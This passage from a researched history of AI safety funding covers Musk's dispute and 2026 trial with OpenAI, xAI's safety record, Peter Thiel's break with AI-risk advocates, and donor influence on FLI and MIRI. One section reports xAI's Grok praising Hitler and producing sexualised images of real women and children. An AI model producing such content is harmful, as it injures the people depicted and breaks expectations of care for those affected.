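By 2017 the founders thought that building AGI would cost far more than donors would give. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever leaned towards adding a for-profit company. According to OpenAI's 2024 post, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the board and the job of chief executive. In early 2018 he proposed instead that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". The others rejected both proposals.

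On 20 September 2017, during these talks, Musk emailed his partners that he had had enough. They could leave and start something on their own, or they could continue OpenAI as a non-profit. He would stop funding them until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and sat on OpenAI's board.

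That September, Brockman wrote in his personal notes that this was the only chance "to get out from Elon", and he wondered what would take him to $1 billion. In November, after the assurances, he wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. If they created one three months later, he added, "then it was a lie" to say they were committed to the non-profit. He also thought it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk, and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him.

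These notes are the best evidence for Musk's side, because Brockman wrote them at the time and had no reason to help Musk. They show that at least one founder was considering a for-profit company while reassuring a major donor. But they record only Brockman's changing thoughts, and OpenAI did not announce its for-profit arm until 16 months later.

Musk's own testimony suggests that he did not object to profit in itself. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that he told the jury he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit company and would not give him a fair share of it. He would not have wanted a share if he thought OpenAI should never make money for investors. Making OpenAI part of Tesla, a publicly traded company, would also have been hard to reconcile with the "philanthropic endeavor" he said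 he wanted. The quarrel seems to have been mostly about who would control OpenAI.

When Musk held back his money, Hoffman covered salaries and running costs, according to OpenAI. On 20 February 2018 Musk resigned from the board but agreed to keep donating and advising.

### How the for-profit company grew

OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. Investors would receive a "capped return", and the charity would get a share of the remaining profits only after investors had reached the cap, which was "north of $250 billion" according to the ruling. OpenAI then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company.

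Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. In March 2018, when Altman shared plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had written, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that its staff could build a closed, for-profit business.

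### The charitable trust claim

Musk sued in a California state court in early 2024, dropped that case, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. His main claim was that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Under California law, such a trust requires a shown intention to create it, property for it to hold, and a charitable purpose. Musk argued that he had given money for a non-profit that would develop AI openly and safely, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a closed business that enriched them. He also claimed unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else, and accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI break the trust.

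If Musk had won, the defendants might have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's own charity, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He did not ask for the money for himself. His expert witness attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company.

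In its request for a ruling without a trial, OpenAI (2025) gave several reasons why the case should fail:

- Musk had no right to sue, because the donor-advised funds and YC.org had made the cash donations, not him.
- His gifts had created no charitable trust, since he had attached no specific purpose to them.
- Nobody had misled him in a way the law recognises, and he had not reasonably relied on what they told him.
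- He had waited too long to sue.

Musk could have restricted his gifts to OpenAI in writing. His 2015 gift to FLI came with limits on yearly spending, but for OpenAI he relied on the founding documents and his partners' emails. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot stop a non-profit from becoming a for-profit company.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial, because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. But in January 2026 she refused to dismiss his case. She found that he had the right to sue, citing an earlier California case in which a donor paid for a professorship in heart surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, to support basic research. The university took the money but did not hire anyone qualified, and the court let the donor sue.

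She ruled only that a jury should hear the case, not that OpenAI had done anything wrong. At that stage, a judge has to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the person suing.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and adopted it in a formal order two days later.

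The deadline depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, about the conduct he complained of. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so he would lose it if he had known before 5 August 2021. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives later cut-off dates for the other two claims, August 2022 and November 2021. The August 2022 date fits the two-year limit for unjust enrichment, and the November 2021 date probably applies to Microsoft, which Musk added to the case in November 2024.

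Musk argued that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the cap on profits, or at least that he did not know of it until then. OpenAI replied that he had known about the for-profit company for years. The judge's ruling contains most of the relevant dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit company; Musk did not reply |
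| 6 March 2019 | Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement; Musk again did not reply |
| 11 March 2019 | Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm |
| September 2020 | Musk made his last payment and wrote that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI |
| 5 August 2021 | Cut-off date for the charitable trust claim |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion |
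| 5 August 2024 | Musk sued in federal court |

The verdict is easy to understand given these dates. Musk complained in public in 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, which made it hard to persuade a jury that he first saw the problem in 2023. In Musk's favor, the judge found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was or that OpenAI had moved nearly all its assets out of the charity. The jury evidently thought he knew enough without those details.

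Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said the verdict was substantive and "not a technical decision." Both were partly right, because the jury rejected Musk's account of what he knew and when, an important part of his story, but did not decide whether OpenAI did anything wrong. Following the verdict form, jurors stopped once they found that a claim had been filed too late, so they never considered whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Microsoft had helped.

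So nobody knows whether emails and a founding statement would have been enough to hold OpenAI to its original purpose if Musk had sued in 2019, which is the main question for other donors.

### The appeal and the other lawsuits

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal. Parties usually have to wait for the end of a case before appealing, and some of his claims in this one are still undecided. On 19 May he asked the judge to issue a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal sooner. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary written after 10 August 2026, she had not yet issued one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his promise to appeal.

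An appeal would be difficult because when Musk learned of OpenAI's conduct is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers suggested the same, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

Reports that Musk's side has already gone to the appeals court refer to a different lawsuit, in which his AI company, xAI, accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres by hiring xAI's staff. xAI filed a notice of appeal in that case in July 2026 (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

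The undecided part of the Oakland case is about competition. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing other AI companies. The judge has expressed doubts about this, given the "fierce competition" in AI. In July 2026 she appointed a mediator to help the two sides settle. OpenAI has its own claims against Musk, which he denies. His companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over the use of ChatGPT on iPhones, and that trial is due to start on 15 March 2027. Apple was also a defendant until it settled in September 2026.

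These other cases all concern xAI's place in the market rather than safety, which supports OpenAI's argument that Musk sues partly to hurt a competitor. He could also have a sincere complaint about the charity. In 2020, more than two years before he had a competing company, he accused OpenAI of abandoning openness.

### The pause letter and xAI

On 22 March 2023, FLI published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. Musk was one of the letter's best-known signatories. His foundation had given FLI another $4 million since the 2015 gift, but the charity no longer depended on him after Buterin's cryptocurrency donation.

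Musk founded xAI the same month, according to Infobae's *Musk retira demanda contra Apple por ChatGPT, pero sigue contra OpenAI* (2026), though the public did not hear about the company until later. A six-month pause would have held back OpenAI while xAI hired researchers and bought chips, so Musk had a commercial reason to sign. He had also been warning about AI for almost nine years, and many people with no company to promote signed the same letter. His signature does not show whether commercial interest or concern about AI mattered more to him.

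xAI came with a new theory of safety. At its launch in July 2023, Musk said that the safest AI would be one that was "maximally curious" and tried to understand the universe. Such a machine would want to keep humanity, he thought, because a world with people in it is more interesting than one without. This replaced OpenAI's original answer, which relied on who owned the technology, with a claim about the goals of the machine itself.

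A curious machine might want people to exist and still treat them badly, just as a scientist who finds mice interesting may keep them in cages. It might also find something else more interesting than people. And Musk's argument assumes that developers can reliably give a machine the goal of understanding the universe, although Yudkowsky, Russell and others had been trying to solve the problem of how to control a machine's goals.

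xAI also did not keep the legal safeguards that Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning. It started as a Nevada benefit corporation, a for-profit company that promises to consider the public good. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission. The two cases differ legally because xAI was never a charity and took no donations. But the change makes it harder to believe that Musk considered a company's legal form an essential protection. xAI is now part of SpaceX.

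### xAI's safety record

Outside reviewers have rated xAI poorly. For the AI Safety Index, published by the charity FLI, independent experts grade companies on matters such as risk assessment, published safety plans and preparation for AGI. They gave xAI a D overall in July 2025 and again that December, below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Musk helped to establish FLI as a funder of research, so it had more reason to favor him than to mark him down. However, the experts rely heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive company can score worse than its internal practices deserve.

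In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on safety testing that its main competitors usually publish. Researchers at two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly criticised the omission, which anyone could check. xAI published a report on the model the following month. The day before the release, Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologised for the posts a few days later.

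A more serious failure followed around the start of 2026, when users of X got Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. This harm was different from the loss of control that Musk usually warns about, and preventing it required no new research. Other companies already blocked most such requests, which suggests that xAI was slower than its competitors to take well-known precautions.

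### Whether Musk turned against AI safety

Musk turned against OpenAI. He has sued it in three disputes, mocked Altman in public and asked a court to dismantle its business. But he has continued to say that AI might destroy humanity, and in 2024 he put the chance at 10 or 20 percent.

Musk has sometimes supported rules that would bind xAI. In August 2024, three weeks after suing OpenAI in federal court, he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Musk's support for the bill was stronger evidence of real concern than his signing of the pause letter, because the bill would have applied to xAI permanently.

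Musk's most recent statement came after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry on 12 September 2026 to slow AI development. Amodei's proposals included letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordination between developers, and cooperation between countries. Musk posted, "Dario is right," ANI reported, but his post did not commit xAI to anything. Altman also agreed and promised that OpenAI would accept outside evaluators, as Anthropic had.

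Musk turned hostile to OpenAI but remained worried about the risk from AI, though he changed his mind about how to address it. In 2015 he paid other people to study the problem and helped start OpenAI as a charity that was supposed to share its work. Since 2023 most of his effort on AI has gone into xAI, which he controls, and his worry has had little visible effect on how the company behaves.

Musk helped start OpenAI when he distrusted Google with DeepMind, and xAI when he later distrusted Altman with OpenAI. Starting another laboratory makes sense to anyone who trusts Musk more than his rivals, if the main danger is that the wrong person will control AGI. But if the danger is that developers will race to build AI they can't control, each new laboratory increases it.

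## Why Peter Thiel turned against AI safety advocacy

Thiel came to object to warnings about AI, whereas Musk kept making them after falling out with an organisation he had funded. In autumn 2025 Thiel told an audience in San Francisco that Yudkowsky, whose institute he had supported for years, was one of the "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Thiel has explained several times why he lost faith in the institute, but only long after he stopped giving to it, so what he said while still a donor is better evidence of what he wanted from it.

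### What Thiel said while he was giving

The journalist Ronald Bailey interviewed Thiel at the second Singularity Summit in September 2007 for Reason's *Technology Is at the Center*. Bailey asked about Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted humanity to give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because he thought they were too dangerous. Thiel replied that if good people gave them up, bad people would develop them. He said Joy's plan could work only with "basically a totalitarian world-state" controlling technology everywhere, and that he preferred to "hit the accelerator really hard".

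He was already making much of his 2025 argument in a year when he was one of the institute's largest donors, and he saw no conflict between the two. Asked why he supported the institute, he said its people were really smart and working on an important problem. He liked to fund work that would take 20 to 40 years to produce results, because companies would not wait that long and governments and universities found it too unconventional. He also thought it was worth making sure that technology's path was "positive rather than negative". He would not estimate the probability of the Singularity, and thought it might come from biotechnology or enhanced human brains instead of computers.

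At the 2009 Summit, Thiel asked the audience to raise their hands for the dangers that worried them. About 10 percent chose robots killing people and about 30 percent chose a Singularity that takes too long, according to a live report in The New Atlantis. He feared the delay most because people borrow against future growth, and if it fails they cannot repay their debts and society becomes unstable. He said stability depended on a "Good Singularity", which suggests he cared how it turned out as well as when it came. According to the same report, he said on a panel with Yudkowsky that once he had learned of the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

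In 2013, Thiel was still on good terms with people worried about AI, and he was one of the main speakers at the first Effective Altruism Summit. An attendee, Morgan, probably describes this talk in an undated blog post, *Effective Altruism Summit*. She reports that he wanted more new technology and less copying of existing technology around the world. When she asked why technological progress was good, given that it had made factory farming possible, he answered that shifting resources towards new technology would benefit everyone, including poor countries. Her short post doesn't mention any disagreement over AI. Thiel spoke at the summit again in 2014.

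### How he described the break

In a 2022 talk, Thiel described his disappointment with the institute. He said he had realised around 2015 that its people no longer seemed to be working hard on AGI and had become more pessimistic about it. He repeated the story at the Oxford Union, a student debating society, in January 2023. New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the passage. Thiel remembered the institute as "accelerationist" and utopian, wanting faster progress with a little care. By 2015, he said, it had turned into an "escapist Burning Man camp", a reference to the festival in the Nevada desert, and had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite". He uses "Luddite" for anyone who wants to stop technology.

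Thiel said a post Yudkowsky published in April 2022 had confirmed his suspicion. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of controlling an AI's goals and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. Thiel gave no technical reason to think Yudkowsky was wrong, but he took the despair as a sign that something had gone wrong with AI safety advocates.

In November 2023, Thiel warned Sam Altman over dinner in Los Angeles about effective altruists at OpenAI. He said that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company" to accept their ideas, according to Hagey's biography of Altman, as reported in The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*. Altman played down the danger, noting that Musk, who also had strong fears about AI, had already left.

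OpenAI's board dismissed Altman soon afterwards, which made the warning look prophetic, but the staff's response is evidence against it. So many employees threatened to leave that the board had to take Altman back. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was surprised that employees had not welcomed Altman's removal, as more of them should have if Yudkowsky had won over half the company. The Decoder concludes that safety concerns were central to the dismissal, but its article contains at least as much evidence that the problem was Altman's honesty. The directors acted on documents accusing him of misleading colleagues, and he had reportedly given the board incorrect information about the launch of a new model.

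Thiel was generous to his opponents in 2024. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in February that people should take apocalyptic fears about AI seriously. On Joe Rogan's podcast that August, he said he disliked effective altruists but thought they were "winning the arguments". *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), which transcribes the exchange, also quotes him as saying that a company promising to build AI ethically might well cut corners. He said he would probably become a Luddite too if the best story Silicon Valley could tell ended with people going to the glue factory like old horses. He expected governments to regulate AI heavily or ban it.

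He gave his fullest account in four closed lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and journalists obtained recordings. In the first, on 15 September, he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer* quotes the remarks from audio obtained by The Washington Post. He made the remark about legionnaires, which also named Nick Bostrom, in the second lecture, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*.

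Thiel has continued to discuss the Antichrist in 2026. The Spectator's *I want to stop the Antichrist* takes its title from his description of his aim. In July he published his second essay on the subject in First Things, a religious magazine. According to Fortune (2026), the essay describes the Antichrist as a leader obsessed with peace who talks about safety, ethics and global coordination and brings countries' regulations into line with one another.

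### The argument and its vocabulary

Without the theology, Thiel's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Technical progress has mostly stalled since about 1970, and people in a society that doesn't grow end up fighting over what there is.
2. AI is the main exception.
3. People who fear that AI or some other technology will destroy the world will accept a world government to control it.
4. Such a government would be at least as bad as the dangers it guards against, because nobody could escape it or undo it.
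5. So the people who spread the fear are dangerous.

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who takes Christ's place and gains power over the world before the end of history. Thiel uses the word for a person or a system that sets up a permanent world government by promising safety. Armageddon is his word for the catastrophe people want to be safe from, such as a nuclear war or a runaway AI. His legionnaires are people who prepare the way for the Antichrist by arguing for global control. Thiel named Yudkowsky both as a legionnaire and as the kind of person the Antichrist would be.

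Thiel told Cowen that the idea came partly from a plot hole in two novels. In the years before the First World War, the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson each wrote about a world dictator. Neither could explain how the dictator took over, beyond having him give hypnotic speeches that made people surrender. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons made the plot easy to write, because a modern Antichrist would win power by constantly talking about Armageddon.

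### Stagnation and AI

Thiel first made the claim about stagnation publicly in 2011, according to The Harvard Salient, though his 2009 talk already contained much of it. New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) quotes him agreeing, in The New York Times in June 2025, with a summary of the claim that digital technology was a smaller breakthrough than people had hoped and the world was otherwise stuck. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), he pointed out that millennials are having a harder time than their parents did at their age. He also guessed that there are about 100 times as many PhD holders as a century ago. If science is advancing no faster than it did then, the average PhD holder is 99 percent less productive.

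Many economists agree that American productivity has grown more slowly since the early 1970s, apart from about ten years around 2000. But it has kept growing, and some of Thiel's evidence is weak. In 2009 he said that American wages had been flat since 1973 while working hours had risen. A reader of the live report replied that he had left out benefits such as health insurance, and that average hours had fallen from 1,888 a year to 1,792. The calculation about PhDs doesn't show what caused the problem either. Cowen thinks scientists made the easy discoveries first, in which case less regulation would help only a little.

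The University of Washington's *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) objects to the way Thiel separates "bits" (computing) from "atoms" (the physical world). Software has changed how people farm, move goods and search for drugs, so progress in computing is also progress elsewhere. This is a fair objection to the sharp distinction, but it does not explain why productivity grew so slowly while computers spread.

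Thiel's view of AI causes more trouble for his argument. He has compared it to the internet in the late 1990s, and he told The New York Times that he was not sure it would be enough to end the stagnation. If AI is only that important, slowing it down would do some harm but would not endanger the future of civilisation. AI powerful enough to rescue a stagnant world would probably also be very dangerous. Yudkowsky expects machines far more capable than people, while Thiel called talk of a godlike intelligence "futuristic transhumanist nonsense". This disagreement matters more than either man's views on governments, but Thiel has said little about it.

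### From fear to world government

Thiel's main evidence for this step is the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cowen suggested that the world was more likely to break up into disorder than to unite under one ruler, and said he could hardly imagine China taking over India. Thiel answered that he had once expected chaos too, but that there had instead been little terrorism and a great deal of surveillance, and that it had become hard even to keep a secret Swiss bank account. When Cowen asked what he would measure to tell whether the world was muddling through, Thiel said in Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology* (2024) that he did not think it was "a really empirical question", which makes his prediction hard to test.

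Nuclear weapons are a better test, and Thiel brings them up himself. After 1945, some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb argued that the choice was "one world or none". Few people have had better reasons to fear for civilisation, yet they got rival alliances, arms control treaties and inspectors instead of a world government.

Thiel tells part of this history differently. He told Rogan that India's nuclear test in 1974 showed how easily a country could turn civilian reactors to military use. He thought this left a choice between an unfair rule that allowed only some countries to have the technology and a world government to police everyone. The compromise, he said, was to regulate nuclear power until new plants became too expensive. But most countries had already accepted the unfair rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and commits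 nearly every other country to do without nuclear weapons. Even on Thiel's account, countries held back a frightening technology for fifty years without a world government.

A treaty on AI would not need a world government. Yudkowsky has called for "a simple stop to the race for superintelligence by international treaty". Countries that signed would give up one activity and let others check that they had done so. They would keep control of their own armies, courts, taxes and elections, whereas a world government would have authority over all of those and no country could leave it.

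Thiel's worry is more reasonable when it comes to enforcement. The world survived North Korea leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building a bomb, but if Yudkowsky is right, it would not survive one country leaving an AI treaty and building a superintelligence. He accepted the consequence in Time magazine in 2023, writing that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre used to break the rules. Inspectors could at first watch a few large data centres and chip factories, but they would have to watch many more people if researchers learned to train dangerous systems with less computing power. A permanent ban could therefore become steadily more intrusive, but this does not show that any treaty leads to tyranny.

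There were also few signs in 2024 that fear of AI was prevailing. A month after Thiel told Rogan that AI's critics were winning, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill much milder than a treaty.

Thiel can reply that a world government could exist without being called one. In his third lecture he described tax treaties, sanctions and the tracking of payments as parts of an "Antichrist-like system". He told The New York Times that American regulators already decide which drugs and reactors the world may use, because other countries follow them. But those countries choose to follow American regulators and can stop. If every kind of international cooperation counts as a step towards the Antichrist, this part of Thiel's argument is true by definition.

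### What Bostrom wrote about surveillance

Thiel's favourite evidence is Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been useful or mixed, but one might be black, meaning an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. For example, if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials, then with enough people, somebody would have used one.

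Bostrom then considers four ways the world could protect itself. It could restrict technological development, prevent any large population from having the usual range of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, he describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear around the neck. Software would analyze the recordings and alert human officers.

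Bostrom's list is a set of possibilities, though Thiel called it a programme when he read it aloud in 2022. Bostrom had little hope for the first two. He did not claim to know that the world is vulnerable in this way. He thought the case for surveillance and global governance was only as strong as the chance that it is, and had to be weighed against the dangers. One danger he named is that a harmful ideology could capture a world government and permanently prevent people from trying alternatives, which is very close to Thiel's own fear.

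Thiel was also wrong to tell Cowen that the paper was about how to stop AI risks, since it deals with dangerous technology in general. But he was right that Bostrom took total surveillance seriously as something humanity might one day need. Readers who share none of Thiel's theology have objected to that idea too. Some of them, in the rationalist community, argued that a state with such powers would attract people who wanted to abuse them, and would have its own reasons to develop terrible weapons.

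### Tyranny compared with extinction

People who study existential risk have long discussed the risk of a totalitarian world government, though Thiel complains that they leave it out. Bostrom listed a repressive global regime among existential risks in 2002, and *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he co-edited in 2008, has a chapter on totalitarianism by the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan. A permanent tyranny would also fit the usual definition of existential risk, because humanity would permanently lose most of its prospects.

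The disagreement is about how likely each disaster is, and whether guarding against one makes the other more likely. Thiel told Cowen that a totalitarian world government was "at least as scary as the others", and he has called it irreversible. Extinction is irreversible too, and people living under a tyranny would have some chance of overthrowing it. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 1 percent and the danger that a treaty becomes a tyranny at 10 percent should probably side with Thiel, but someone with Yudkowsky's estimates should not. Thiel says that such risks are hard to measure and gives no figures, so he has not shown that the treaty is the greater risk.

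AI could also make a tyranny easier to run, as Thiel recognises. He told Cowen that AI might be a centralising technology and recalled once calling it communist. To watch everyone, a government would need software much like what he wants companies to develop quickly.

### Whether the people who warn are dangerous

Even if every other step of the argument held, the conclusion would not follow. A would-be dictator can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, so the chance that a warning will be exploited is not evidence of whether it is true. Thiel's lectures carry the same risk, since he also talks constantly about a coming catastrophe and asks people to resist those who would bring it about. He partly admits this. He thinks the *katechon*, a Greek word from the New Testament for whatever holds the Antichrist back, can itself become the Antichrist, and in his lectures he described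 the United States as a candidate for both.

Thiel's main biblical text is a line from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians in which people say "peace and safety" just before destruction comes. He quotes it often and treats the phrase as the Antichrist's slogan. Commentators usually take Paul to mean that people will feel secure and the end will surprise them. On that reading, the line fits people who insist that AI is safe better than it fits Yudkowsky.

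Yudkowsky wants to stop one line of research, not "stop all science". He has suggested that humanity use the time gained to make people more intelligent, an old transhumanist ambition. Thunberg and Yudkowsky campaign against different dangers and have little in common beyond thinking that governments should restrain an industry.

Thiel's defenders include Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir with him and is therefore not a neutral reader. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* praises Thiel's confidence in bringing the Bible into the debate. The libertarian magazine Reason found Thiel's fear of a state with no limits familiar and mostly sound, though it noted that he also praised the CIA for acting as a law unto itself during the Cold War. One can share that fear without thinking that Yudkowsky is helping to bring such a state about.

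### Explaining the turn

Thiel hardly changed his mind on the main point. In 2007 he already wanted faster progress and thought that stopping dangerous technology would take a totalitarian world state. If anything, he takes the dangers more seriously now. In 2007 he said Joy was so far off the mark that he was "not even wrong". In 2024 he told Rogan that the world could have blown itself up if weapons had kept improving as fast as they once did, and that stagnation might have protected it. His tone changed much more. The religious language came late, although WORLD's *A remarkable word of warning* shows that he was already touring with talks on the Antichrist around the time of the Oxford speech.

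Thiel says the institute changed. He is partly right, but his dates are unreliable. The institute's hurry to build a superintelligence belongs to its earliest years, and Yudkowsky had concluded that AI could kill everyone by default before Thiel gave him any money. But in Thiel's first years as a donor, the institute also planned to build AGI, helped start OpenCog and ran a Summit full of optimists. By 2013 it had dropped all of this to concentrate on mathematical research, which fits his complaint that by 2015 nobody was pushing AI forward. His complaint about despair fits less well, because the institute's public pessimism came years later. He may be misremembering the mood of 2022 as the mood of the year he lost interest.

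Another possibility is that Thiel never shared the institute's aim and thought he was paying people to build AGI. Karnofsky suspected something like this in 2012, when he could find no endorsement from Thiel of the institute's particular views. But Thiel cannot have misunderstood completely, since Bailey's article describes making AI friendly as the institute's chief goal, and Thiel himself remembers its people saying they had to make sure AGI was friendly. He seems to have thought that safety and speed went together, and he had no need to choose between them as long as the institute offered both.

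Thiel's investments may also have shaped his views. Self-interest more plausibly explains his growing hostility than his original opinions, because safety advocates now want rules that could cost AI investors a great deal. Gizmodo notes that his Antichrist is bound to threaten his business interests, and Fortune writes that the figure looks "exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel". But he held these opinions before he had any known stake in an AGI company. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he seemed unenthusiastic when someone asked investors at that year's Summit about AI. He also kept giving to the institute for several years after his firm bought shares in DeepMind.

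Politics has a similar weakness as an explanation. The Nation (2025) connects Thiel's support for Donald Trump in 2016 with his belief that only a great shock could end the stagnation. On that account, his politics and his view of AI safety both grew out of an older idea, so his politics need not have caused his view of AI safety.

The evidence best fits the view that Thiel's priorities stayed much the same while the institute dropped the half of its work he cared about most. His private aims remain unclear, and the records below would help to clarify them.

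| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Thiel changed | Letters from before 2010 in which he favoured delaying AGI until it was safe |
| The institute changed | Messages from 2012 to 2015 in which he objected to its new direction |
| He thought he was funding builders | Early funding proposals that promised him an AGI |
| Investments or politics | A pattern of opposing only those rules that hurt his companies or his allies |

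Thiel's company Palantir sells governments software for analysing data about people, and Douthat suggested to him in a New York Times interview that an Antichrist might find it useful. If Thiel's main fear is a state that sees everything, he should want strict limits on such tools, including Palantir's. In his lectures he criticised financial surveillance and how hard it is to hide money from tax collectors, but he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg as the Antichrist's helpers, and none of them sells surveillance software.

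## How the early donors affected research agendas and public image

Thiel was the Singularity Institute's best-known donor and sat on its board of advisors, but he evidently had little control over it, since it dropped the work he cared about most. Donors can still influence research without giving orders. They may choose people who already want to do the work they favor, which affects which plans go ahead even if nobody changes their plans. Researchers may also guess what a donor wants and adjust their work, or at least how they describe it.

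Donor control usually shows up in grant conditions and board seats. If donors only select which charities to fund, a charity's plans should look much the same before and after a gift. Anticipation is the hardest to detect, because few people write down that they chose a project to please a funder.

### Conditions and board seats

The known conditions on Musk's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) limited how fast it could spend the money but did not favour any particular subject. Open Philanthropy gave far less to the round, but its adviser Dario Amodei supported particular proposals, and this had a more visible effect on who won grants.

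The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund gave donors the most formal control, through seats on its governing board, but its two largest recipients also had seats. At OpenAI, Musk was co-chair and the largest known early donor. He left after his partners refused his request for control.

### Plans before and after the gifts

| Organisation | Before the gift | After the gift | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
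| FLI, 2015 | Published research priorities covering law, economics, security and control of advanced AI | Attached the same document to its call for proposals | Selection |
| MIRI, 2017 | Had begun keeping more of its results private | Continued to do so, and hired faster | Selection |
| Oxford and Cambridge, 2015 | Bostrom was already writing about the risks of advanced AI | Published reports on AI policy, openness and races between developers | Selection, perhaps with some anticipation |

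FLI's announcement supports the view that Musk chose to fund an existing research agenda. It described the open letter from AI researchers and then said Musk's donation would support "precisely this type of research", a passage reproduced in Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* (2015). The money turned FLI from a group of volunteers who organised meetings into a grantmaker, but it did not give the group a new research agenda. FLI's 2018 grant round concentrated on AGI, which was closer to Musk's main worry, but there is no sign that he asked for the change.

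The grant to Oxford and Cambridge may have mattered more because it funded a centre than because it funded work on AI policy. FLI had invited proposals for a centre on AI policy, and Bostrom proposed one. Without that invitation, he might have asked for money for individual researchers instead.

The evidence from MIRI is better because MIRI published detailed reviews of its own work. In its review of 2017, MIRI wrote that it had been withholding more of its results since early that year. The first large cryptocurrency gift arrived at the end of May and Open Philanthropy's bigger grant in October, so neither can have started the secrecy. MIRI's income more than doubled in 2017, but it spent just under $2.1 million, less than the $2.25 million it had estimated, so the gifts can't have changed much of that year's research. MIRI said the gifts let it pursue its plans for growth "with a lot more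 confidence".

MIRI also did some things that a charity trying to please Open Philanthropy would probably have avoided. Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted that MIRI's theoretical work would help if advanced AI came from deep learning, yet MIRI put less effort into its agenda for making machine learning systems safe. It had found that agenda harder to make progress on, and the researchers working on it left for other projects. This account comes from MIRI itself, and a charity is unlikely to admit that it chose research to attract money, but these choices are hard to explain as an attempt to do so.

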